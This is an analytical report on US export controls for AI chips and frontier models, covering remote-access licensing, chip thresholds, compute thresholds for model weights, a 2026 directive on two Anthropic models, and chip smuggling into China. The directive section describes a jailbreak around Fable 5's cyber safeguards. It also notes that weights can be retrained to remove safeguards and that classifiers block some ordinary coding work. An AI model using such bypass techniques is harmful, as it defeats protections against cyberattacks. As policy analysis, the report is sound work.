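The broadest part of the rule concerns remote access. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips had been renting them in other countries, including some in Southeast Asia, and that this part of the rule is meant to close that gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre in any country will give companies from Macau or D:5 countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

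An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a data centre's capacity between sites that work as one. Suppose an operator has data centres in Singapore and in Johor, across the Malaysian border, and rents 500 H100s in each to the same Chinese company. Each site supplies about 7.9 million TPP. If the operator has linked the sites to share work, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the licence requirement applies.

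The rule is less clear about whether to count several customers' computing power together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 H100s, none comes near the threshold alone, but together they use about 32 million TPP. BIS refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" and in another for "companies". Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping these customers' computing power separate from everyone else's, and identifies the counting method as a subject for public comments.

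An older control may still apply below the threshold. BIS already required a licence for chips exported "for" a company from Macau or a D:5 country, and it now interprets that word to include cases where such a company is the main remote user. Holland & Knight quote the test as more than 50% of the data centre's computing power. A facility with 600 H100s that rents 400 to a Chinese company supplies only 6.3 million TPP but would exceed the 50% limit.

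According to Holland & Knight, the new control also covers a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. An exporter must be able to show what checks the data centre makes on its customers, including checks on who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

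These duties continue after the chips arrive. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that starts serving a large Chinese customer two years later needs a licence at that point, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that already had such customers on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That wording puts their next delivery of chips at risk but does not state a penalty for continuing the service.

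Officials review these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the policy on direct sales. If a Chinese company wants to install 1,000 B200s in Shanghai, the licence application faces a presumption of denial. If the company instead rents 1,000 B200s in a large Malaysian data centre, where it is a minority user, the operator's application has no presumption for or against approval.

### The present country grades

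The table gives the position at the beginning of December 2026 for the two main classes of AI chip.

| Destination or user | Licence | Starting point for officials |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries, including Germany, Poland and India | No | None |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil: American-owned recipients | No, but monthly reports | None |
| The same five countries: all other recipients | Yes | Case-by-case review |
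| D:1 and D:4 countries outside A:5, A:6 and D:5, such as Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| UAE: approved recipients | No | None |
| UAE: all other recipients | Yes | Not clear; a company can ask to join the approved list |
| China and Macau: H200-class and weaker chips | Yes | Case-by-case review, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| Macau and D:5 countries: other chips | Yes | Presumption of denial |
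| Data centres anywhere that supply more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or D:5 countries | Yes | Case-by-case review |

The country groups cannot simply be ranked from lenient to strict. Saudi Arabia is in a group that BIS created for missile concerns, and Kazakhstan is in one for national security concerns, yet applications for both start from a presumption of approval, while applications for Singapore do not. Applications to export H200s to Kuala Lumpur and to Shenzhen both get case-by-case review, but the exporter must meet many more conditions to sell to Shenzhen.

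These oddities arise because BIS has combined lists it drew up for different purposes. The five countries are on a list about diversion, the D groups are older lists about weapons, and the UAE has its own terms.

Chip designers face a separate country list. Contract manufacturers must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs to the strictest export class, and they have fewer ways to show otherwise unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer counts as "authorized". Holland & Knight note that designers headquartered outside A:1, A:5 and Taiwan cannot be authorized. Israel is outside all three, so an Israeli company may have trouble getting a foundry to make and ship its own chips, even though it can buy Nvidia's without a licence.

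### The Malaysian and Polish orders again

Under the Diffusion Rule, the order for 20,000 H100s by a company headquartered in Kuala Lumpur would have had a presumption of approval and used 40% of Malaysia's allocation. During the 18 months of guidance, it would have needed no licence. It now needs one, and officials decide case by case.

Malaysia no longer has a national quota, so the company does not have to apply before its Malaysian competitors do. But it has also lost any assurance of success, because it now has to guess what officials think of Malaysia's customs enforcement. Under the Diffusion Rule, it could calculate how many chips remained in the allocation.

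Small Malaysian buyers are worse off than they would have been under either earlier system. A university that wants 100 H100s could have used the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. BIS has deleted that exception, so the university must apply for a licence unless it has an American parent organization.

The Polish company can now place the same order for 20,000 H100s, or one for 200,000, without a licence, because Poland is in A:5 and on none of the restricted lists. It can also build in Germany on the same terms as a German company, now that the export controls no longer divide the EU's single market.

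The Polish company must still check who its customers are. Its 20,000 chips total 316 million TPP, so 12 million TPP is about 760 chips, or less than 4% of them. If it rents more than that to a Chinese company, it needs a licence from Washington, just as a Malaysian operator would. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's alert, calls it "good news for data centers in allied countries" that the rule does not ban American chips, but warns them to check who owns their customers.

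| Question about the order | Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian buyer | Presumption of approval within a quota | Case-by-case review, no quota |
| Polish buyer | The same as the Malaysian buyer | No licence |
| American buyer building in Malaysia | Universal status, with at most 7% of its computing power there | No licence, monthly reports |
| Renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Allowed for ordinary use; limits on training the most advanced models | Licence |

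The Diffusion Rule graded countries by how much BIS trusted them and limited quantities for all but the most trusted. The new rule lets most countries buy what they like. It focuses on places where BIS thinks chips are diverted and on where the end user is headquartered. Quantity now matters only as a measure of how much computing power reaches a restricted company.

This resolves the complaint about caps entirely and the European complaint almost entirely. It does less to reduce the burden on companies. BIS no longer has to count chips country by country, but data centres around the world have to find out who owns their customers, and sometimes who their customers' customers are.

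### First reactions

The new rule is already being called "AI Diffusion 2.0". The label is partly fair, because both rules apply to data centres all over the world, reserve favourable terms for American companies and make access depend on conduct that Washington approves, but the new rule requires no licence for most countries and sets no country quotas. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer call it the Trump administration's largest expansion of controls on advanced computing so far, and caution that repealing the old rule does not amount to broad deregulation.

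Lawyers also question how far BIS's authority extends. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and transfers of items within a foreign country. But renting out computing time is a service, and the chips stay where they are. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", while the National Law Review says it "breaks new regulatory ground".

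The rule accounts for this difficulty. Sending chips to a data centre that will serve restricted companies is plainly an export, and the rule requires a licence for it. For chips already in place, the rule treats a change of use as a transfer within the country. This has some basis in US regulations, which already defined such a transfer to include a change in an item's end use.

BIS's case is weaker when it applies its reading to past exports. It says the older control on chips exported "for" a Chinese company always also covered chips that the company did not itself receive, and it advises anyone who thought otherwise to report a possible violation. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier data centres "significant but contestable". Companies can point to BIS's own earlier advice that selling remote access fell outside its regulations.

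A court may not settle the matter soon. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from most of the usual grounds for suing a federal agency, so the question is more likely to come up when a company defends itself against a penalty. In the meantime, companies can ask BIS to change the rule by submitting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS warns that its instructions for the monthly reports may also change.

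## Can frontier AI be split into a most sensitive category and the rest?

The November 2026 rule grades countries and users, but its licence requirements still depend on a definition of the item. No item in frontier AI suits such a definition as well as a complete missile does. Chips come closest, because officials can measure them before export and few companies can make them, but many weak chips can do the work of a few strong ones. A trained model's weights are more directly tied to the danger but much easier to copy. The model's capabilities are tied to it more directly still. The United States tried to control capabilities in June 2026, when it required a licence before any foreign person could use two models from Anthropic, an American AI developer.

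### Chips designed to the thresholds

BIS's first chip rule, issued in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Connection speed matters because the thousands of chips used to train a large model must constantly share results. Nvidia's A100, its standard data-centre chip at the time, had a TPP of about 5,000 and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

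Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections to other chips slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was an H100 modified in a similar way. Both chips kept their full speed in the 16-bit arithmetic that AI training relies on. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months in 2024 and reported results close to those of leading American models.

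In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, so both chips fell into the strictest class on TPP alone. It also added a performance density threshold of 5.92, just below the A100's value of about 6.0. A second, weaker class of chip begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, met neither combination. Its TPP of about 2,370 is 1% below the first combination's minimum, and its density of 2.9 is below the second's.

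| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Connection speed (GB/s) | Position for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence since 2022 |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 6.0 | 400 | No licence until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19 | 900 | Licence since 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19 | 400 | No licence until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | No licence until April 2025 |

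The H20 also has faster memory than the H100, at 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350, which helps it run trained models. BIS had limited arithmetic performance, so Nvidia reduced that and kept the fast memory. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, because of its memory and connection speeds, and in July it said it would grant licences. The January 2026 rule on the H200 uses memory speed as a test alongside TPP.

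### Many weak chips in place of a few strong ones

Russia designed the Iskander-E missile to stay below the MTCR's thresholds in much the same way, but its buyer cannot add missiles together. Two rockets that can each carry 250 kg cannot deliver one 500 kg warhead. Training a model consists of arithmetic that engineers can divide among many chips. An H100 does about 6.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H20, so:

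20,000 H100s ≈ 20,000 × 6.7 ≈ 134,000 H20s

At 40% of its rated speed, either cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about five months. The H20s would draw about 54 megawatts instead of 14, even though each chip uses 400 watts rather than 700, and a larger cluster loses more time to communication and breakdowns. These are serious drawbacks for a company, but a government that badly wants a frontier model can accept them.

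A threshold for single chips cannot separate the most sensitive AI from the rest, as the 500 kg and 300 km threshold does for missiles, unless officials also limit quantity. To limit quantity, they have to know who owns the chips and which data centres work together, and neither is a property of the chip itself.

### The 10²⁶ line for model weights

The Diffusion Rule contained the nearest thing so far to a Category I for AI models. BIS required a licence to send a model's weights to any country if the model was closed, meaning its developer did not publish the weights, and had taken at least 10²⁶ operations to train. The requirement also covered some weights that companies produced abroad on US-controlled chips. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that no earlier export control had covered the weights of the most advanced closed models.

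Companies based in the 18 close partners could receive the weights under a licence exception. Most other applicants faced a presumption of denial, even in middle-tier countries, where BIS was more lenient about chips. BIS thus treated weights as more sensitive than chips. Unlike chips, weights can be copied as many times as their holder likes.

BIS exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models less capable than the best open one. Refusing to export a model makes little sense when the buyer can download a better one. But the exemption let foreign developers affect which American models were controlled. If a Chinese company released a stronger open model, every weaker American model would become exempt. Someone would also have had to decide which of two models was more capable, so the control still depended on a judgement about capability, even though BIS set the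 threshold in computing operations.

The control ended on 19 November 2026 along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule, and nobody ever had to apply for a licence under it.

### How a training threshold loses its meaning

Developers can estimate training operations with a simple formula:

Training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

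6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about 3% of the Diffusion Rule's threshold.

Each year the same number of operations produces a more capable model, because developers find better methods. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows such trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. The Diffusion Rule was on the books for 22 months. At that rate, a developer could by the end have matched a 10²⁶ model with far less:

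10²⁶ ÷ 2^(22 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵

Chips also improved. If their speed doubled every 1.43 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the best chips became about 2.4 times as fast over those 22 months. Together, the two trends would shrink the necessary cluster from 20,000 chips to about 1,200.

The first of these rates is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued in 2025 that most of the measured gains from better methods came from changes that help mainly at large scale. If so, a country or company with few chips benefits much less than calculated, and the threshold stays effective for longer against the buyers BIS worries about.

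A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that large models' demand for computing power doubles every 6 to 10 months, which is a 5- to 13-fold increase over 22 months. By then, many unremarkable models from large developers would exceed the threshold, while some dangerous ones would still fall below it.

Reasoning at run time creates a different problem, because users can get better answers from a trained model by giving it more computing power to work through a task in many steps. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that this undermines laws that identify the most capable models by the number of operations used in training, such as the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and an American one of 10²⁶. Some researchers thought at the time that larger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains, but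 his point about thresholds holds either way, since reasoning adds capability whether or not larger runs do.

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, shows how much a little further training can improve a model. DeepSeek built it by training its V3 model further, which added only about 5% to the computing time. On a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students, V3 solved 39% of the problems and R1 solved 80%, about the same as o1, then a leading OpenAI model.

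Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is even cheaper. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train a much smaller open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. After this training, the smaller model solved 73% of the same problems. When DeepSeek instead taught it to reason by trial and error, the model solved 47%.

| Source of capability | Example | Training operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
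|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods | A model that needed 10²⁶ in January 2025, rebuilt in November 2026 | about 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 15% |
| Reasoning at run time | DeepSeek's R1 | about 3.5 × 10²⁴ | under 4% |
| Distillation | Alibaba's 32-billion-weight model after training on R1's answers | about 3.5 × 10²⁴ | under 4% |

Skill at school mathematics is a poor guide to whether a model can help design a weapon, and distilled models tend to contain less knowledge than the models they are distilled from. But a developer can distil a model using only its outputs, so controlling the export of weights does not prevent distillation.

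### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests, especially requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

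Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. The company now needed an individual licence to export either model or make it available to a foreign person anywhere in the world. This applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person as an export to that person's country. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

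Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal powers that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS inform a company that particular exports need a licence because they might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm finds no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person. The Commerce Department also had not previously treated the use of a running model as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill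 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

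Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to the approved American organisations at first, while Anthropic and the government discussed access for partners abroad. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

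### The government's reasons and the company's objections

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's account, given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and export controls were the last resort. He said that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

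Concern about China may have been a further reason. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which raised fears that the group would distil the model.

Anthropic disputed the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the shutdown. It describes the technique as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic says the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that several weaker models found the same ones in later tests. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company also objected to the procedure, arguing that the government should be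 able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair rules. It warned that applying the standard used for Fable 5 to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier models.

The evidence on Fable 5 favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company's own tests and Amazon's report is not public. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's testers considered both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. The government had a better case for Mythos 5, because Anthropic itself says no other model matches it.

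Under the MTCR, the treatment of a system that contains a Category I item depends on whether the buyer can extract or copy that item. The same test fits the dispute over Fable 5, which contained the same model as Mythos 5 but had safeguards that were supposed to keep users from reaching its dangerous abilities. The administration thought the jailbreak had given users access to those abilities, while Anthropic thought it had exposed only harmless ones. Engineers can settle such a question about a missile by examining the hardware, but Anthropic and the government took 18 days of tests and negotiation to settle this one.

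### What the missing country grades cost

MTCR partners also apply the strong presumption of denial to every destination, but Category I items have so few buyers, nearly all of them governments, that officials can consider each case. By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Individual licences could not have worked at that scale, so a licence requirement without exceptions amounted to a ban.

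The directive treated a hospital in Canada the same as a Chinese intelligence service. Even the Diffusion Rule would have let companies in close partner countries receive the weights of such a model, but in June 2026 those companies could not query it.

Some of the people who lost access were helping to make the models safer. The UK government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and its foreign staff would have needed a licence to continue. Rozenshtein warned that a control covering foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault. Lutnick removed the obstacle for these employees two weeks later.

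The list of 26 June in effect graded access by recipient, but it was drawn up after the damage was done. As far as Anthropic's description shows, all the organisations on it were American, so allied governments still had to wait. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned against building on models that somebody might switch off overnight. They compare the episode with satellite navigation, where the mere possibility that the United States would deny access to its GPS signal led Europe to pay for its own system.

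*Mythos Danger False Alarm*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, claims that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, including Chinese developers of open models. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis disagrees with the more alarmed European reactions. He thinks the directive may have reflected a real security concern or been a disproportionate response, but was not a plan to cut off Europe. Both can be right, since a customer who loses a service for 18 days has reason to find a second supplier, whatever the motive behind the directive.

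Country grades alone would not have prevented the shutdown. Anthropic switched the models off because it could not tell which users were foreign, and a rule that exempted Canadians but not Chinese citizens would also have required it to know users' nationalities. Chip rules avoid this problem because they are based on where a company is located and where its parent is headquartered. A similar rule for models could have kept business customers in allied countries connected, though it would have helped individual subscribers less, because a supplier can check a company's registration much more easily than each user's passport.

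The directive also did not grade the item itself. Lutnick named two models without saying what distinguished them from others. On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo asked the department in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) what principled distinctions, if any, it was drawing between advanced models. At a July hearing reported by S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that the decision followed a risk evaluation, but that other departments had not reviewed the directive. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate before a release.

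### Four tests of an item category

A most sensitive category works best when officials can measure an item before export, the threshold for the category stays meaningful, buyers cannot easily copy the item, and harmless uses can be allowed without allowing dangerous ones. Even Category I of the missile controls does not meet all four conditions.

| Test | MTCR Category I | AI chips | Model weights | Capability |
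|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials measure it before export? | Yes | Yes | Partly, from the developer's records | Partly, through long testing |
| Does the line keep its meaning? | Largely for ballistic missiles, less for drones | Only with regular revision | Not for long | Yes, but more models cross it each year |
| Is it hard to copy? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, while the developer keeps the weights, apart from distillation |
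| Can officials separate harmless uses? | Rarely | Only by checking users | No | Partly, through safeguards |

An exporter can work out a chip's total processing performance (TPP) from its data sheet. A model's finished weights do not show how long the training ran, so officials would have to trust or inspect the developer's records. Capability is even harder to measure. Anthropic, the US and British governments and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and Amazon's researchers still found a way around them.

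Testing could become more standardised. Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily others can discover it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features of the models it worries about and publish them as an entry on the control list. An executive order of 2 June 2026 instead gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models need attention. A developer facing a classified test has to ask officials where its model stands, whereas a missile manufacturer can check its product against the Annex.

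The 500 kg payload threshold for missiles has lasted because a country's first nuclear warhead is still heavy. The chip performance threshold of 4,800 matched Nvidia's best chip of 2020, but the B300 now scores more than twelve times as high. BIS can keep the chip threshold useful by revising it, as it did for China in January 2026, but each revision reopens the argument over which chips count as ordinary.

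A capability threshold would be less affected by changes in training methods, because "can break into a company's network without human help" describes the same danger however a model was trained. But the number of models that can do this grows quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that over 18 months the best public models went from almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, with one attempt costing about £65.

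They also describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had said it would publish the weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a harder test involving 41 flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved full control, while the best closed models did so for about 20 flaws on average. The testers had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what customers can get from them. The comparison suggests that a capability can be exclusive to closed models for a time and then appear in a model that anyone can download.

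Model weights are much easier to copy than chips. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, and buying a chip does not teach the buyer how to make another, whereas anyone with one leaked copy of a model's weights can make more. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s but had largely given up controlling it by 2000, because the software and the mathematics spread anyway. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) similarly argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. The comparison with encryption fits open models better than closed ones, because encryption ran on any computer and its principles were in textbooks, while a closed frontier model needs expensive hardware and its developer can guard the weights.

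A supplier can withdraw remote access to a model but cannot recall an exported missile. Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 within hours, though it could not take back the answers the model had already given, which a customer might have saved for distillation. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) therefore recommends several layers of control, including compute thresholds and limits on access to running models, on the assumption that people will get around any single one.

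Missile officials have never found a way to separate harmless uses of space launchers from dangerous ones, which is why they presume denial regardless of purpose. BIS cannot tell from a chip's design how it will be used, so it has to ask about the user. Model weights cannot be limited to harmless uses, because whoever holds them can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards.

Remote access allows some separation, because the developer can inspect each request. Anthropic does this with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with attacks and, to leave a margin for error, many requests that are probably harmless. The classifier Anthropic added in June stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. A programmer who wants to repair a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it may both begin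 by asking the model to find it.

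## Do country tiers keep AI computing power from excluded users?

Country tiers have made the best AI chips harder for Chinese companies to get, but those companies still use them in large numbers. Smugglers have probably moved several hundred thousand chips into China. Chinese developers have also rented chips in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, and BIS did little to stop this before November 2026. The tiers also exclude Russia, Iran and North Korea, but nearly all the evidence concerns China.

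### One missile, many chips

China's M-11 missile weighs 3,800 kg at launch, and a country that develops such a missile has to test it in the open. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg and looks like any other server. Chinese chip sellers have told journalists that they label shipments as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security.

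A missile control fails as soon as one missile gets through, because a single missile is a weapon, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. To build a cluster of 20,000 H100s in China, smugglers would have to move 2,500 servers weighing about 325 tonnes, though they could spread the shipments over many months and many companies. A chip control can therefore let thousands of chips through and still hold a developer back. Its success depends on how many get through and how many China has anyway.

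### How many chips smugglers have moved

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers could not count shipments, so they simulated two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and re-export them. In the other, a working cloud company buys large orders from server makers and sends some of the chips on to China. The researchers ran the simulation many times with random values for unknowns such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. At the median, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, but the share could have been from 1% to 40%.

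Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a newer estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a B200 counts as more than two.) The median is about a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's. CNAS (2023) had put the best case for smugglers at about 4% of world AI chip production in 2025.

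Epoch AI made the calculation twice, from opposite ends of the trade. It first listed the reported cases of chips leaving lawful supply chains, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced that figure, because many allegations are unproven and some chips may never have reached China, and scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody detected. This last step matters most. Suppose that 130,000 of the listed H100-equivalents really arrived:

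| Share of smuggling that comes to light | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 160,000 |
| 25% | about 520,000 |
| 10% | 1.3 million |

Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25% for chip smuggling, influenced by the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling resembles either.

The second calculation starts from sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Journalists have found dozens of these sellers. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 in 2024, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

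Their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks. The second method takes its main assumptions from CNAS, as does a third estimate, of 452,000 H100-equivalents, by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk. In the first method, nearly nine-tenths of the listed total comes from two cases, those of the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, and no court has ruled on either. Epoch AI cites a plea deal for only one case, which involved 1,776 H100s.

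Customs data provide a partial check on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would produce this pattern, because smugglers have to deceive Malaysian customs but have much less reason to deceive Chinese customs. However, trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons too, and not every server contains AI chips.

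The individual shipments researchers can document are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, mostly at institutions with ties to the government and the defence industry. The evidence indicates that smuggling is large, but not whether the total is nearer 300,000 or a million.

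### The main prosecutions

The largest American case concerns Supermicro, whose co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was among three people arrested on 19 March 2026. Prosecutors allege that they diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the defendants allegedly forged documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of the servers to China, in April and May 2025, though it alleges that most of the intermediary's orders ended up there.

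Days later, the FBI arrested three people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. They had allegedly signed certificates falsely stating that the equipment was not going to China. By November 2026, American prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, in a case involving $390 million of transactions. One of them, Li Ming, allegedly told an American supplier that its servers were for his company in Singapore. Prosecutors say he sent them to Malaysia and then to a third destination, which prosecutors have not identified.

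### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, may have been both a lawful cloud provider and a smuggler. Bloomberg and the New York Times describe it as Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, at $4.6 billion. It joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme in November 2023, after naming the Chinese technology company Alibaba as its main customer.

ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on what followed. Megaspeed installed servers in Malaysia and legally rented their computing power to Alibaba. It then allegedly broke the law by sending some of the servers to a company in Shanghai. The Journal's sources say Li Ming took part in Megaspeed's major decisions, but Singapore's charges against him do not name the company.

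The suspicion rests partly on a count of chips. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000, while Nvidia's inspectors had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for

Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, replied that the company had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one", as IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Defends Meetings With Woman* reports. That answer covers the chips Megaspeed had deployed but does not explain where the others were.

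The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 federal agents inspected its premises and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about the company.

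The case became a public scandal in November 2026, when Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities also suspect of spying for China. The Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed on 16 November. Commerce put the company on its trade blacklist a week later, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

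Megaspeed denies breaking the law and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. As of mid-November, nobody had established that it had violated American rules, according to Știrile ProTV's *Compania Megaspeed susține că Alice Huang, aflată în centrul scandalului Nvidia*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters. The blacklisting is an administrative decision and does not establish a violation either. If the allegations are true, officials cut Megaspeed off about two years after they first suspected it, and the missing chips had been in use in China for much of that time.

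### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model on Nvidia chips without smuggling anything. It can sign a contract with a data centre in Malaysia, send its training data there, train the model and bring home the finished weights, which fit on an ordinary hard drive even for a large model. It can then run the model in China on Chinese chips. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with drives full of training data and planned to return with trained models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025).

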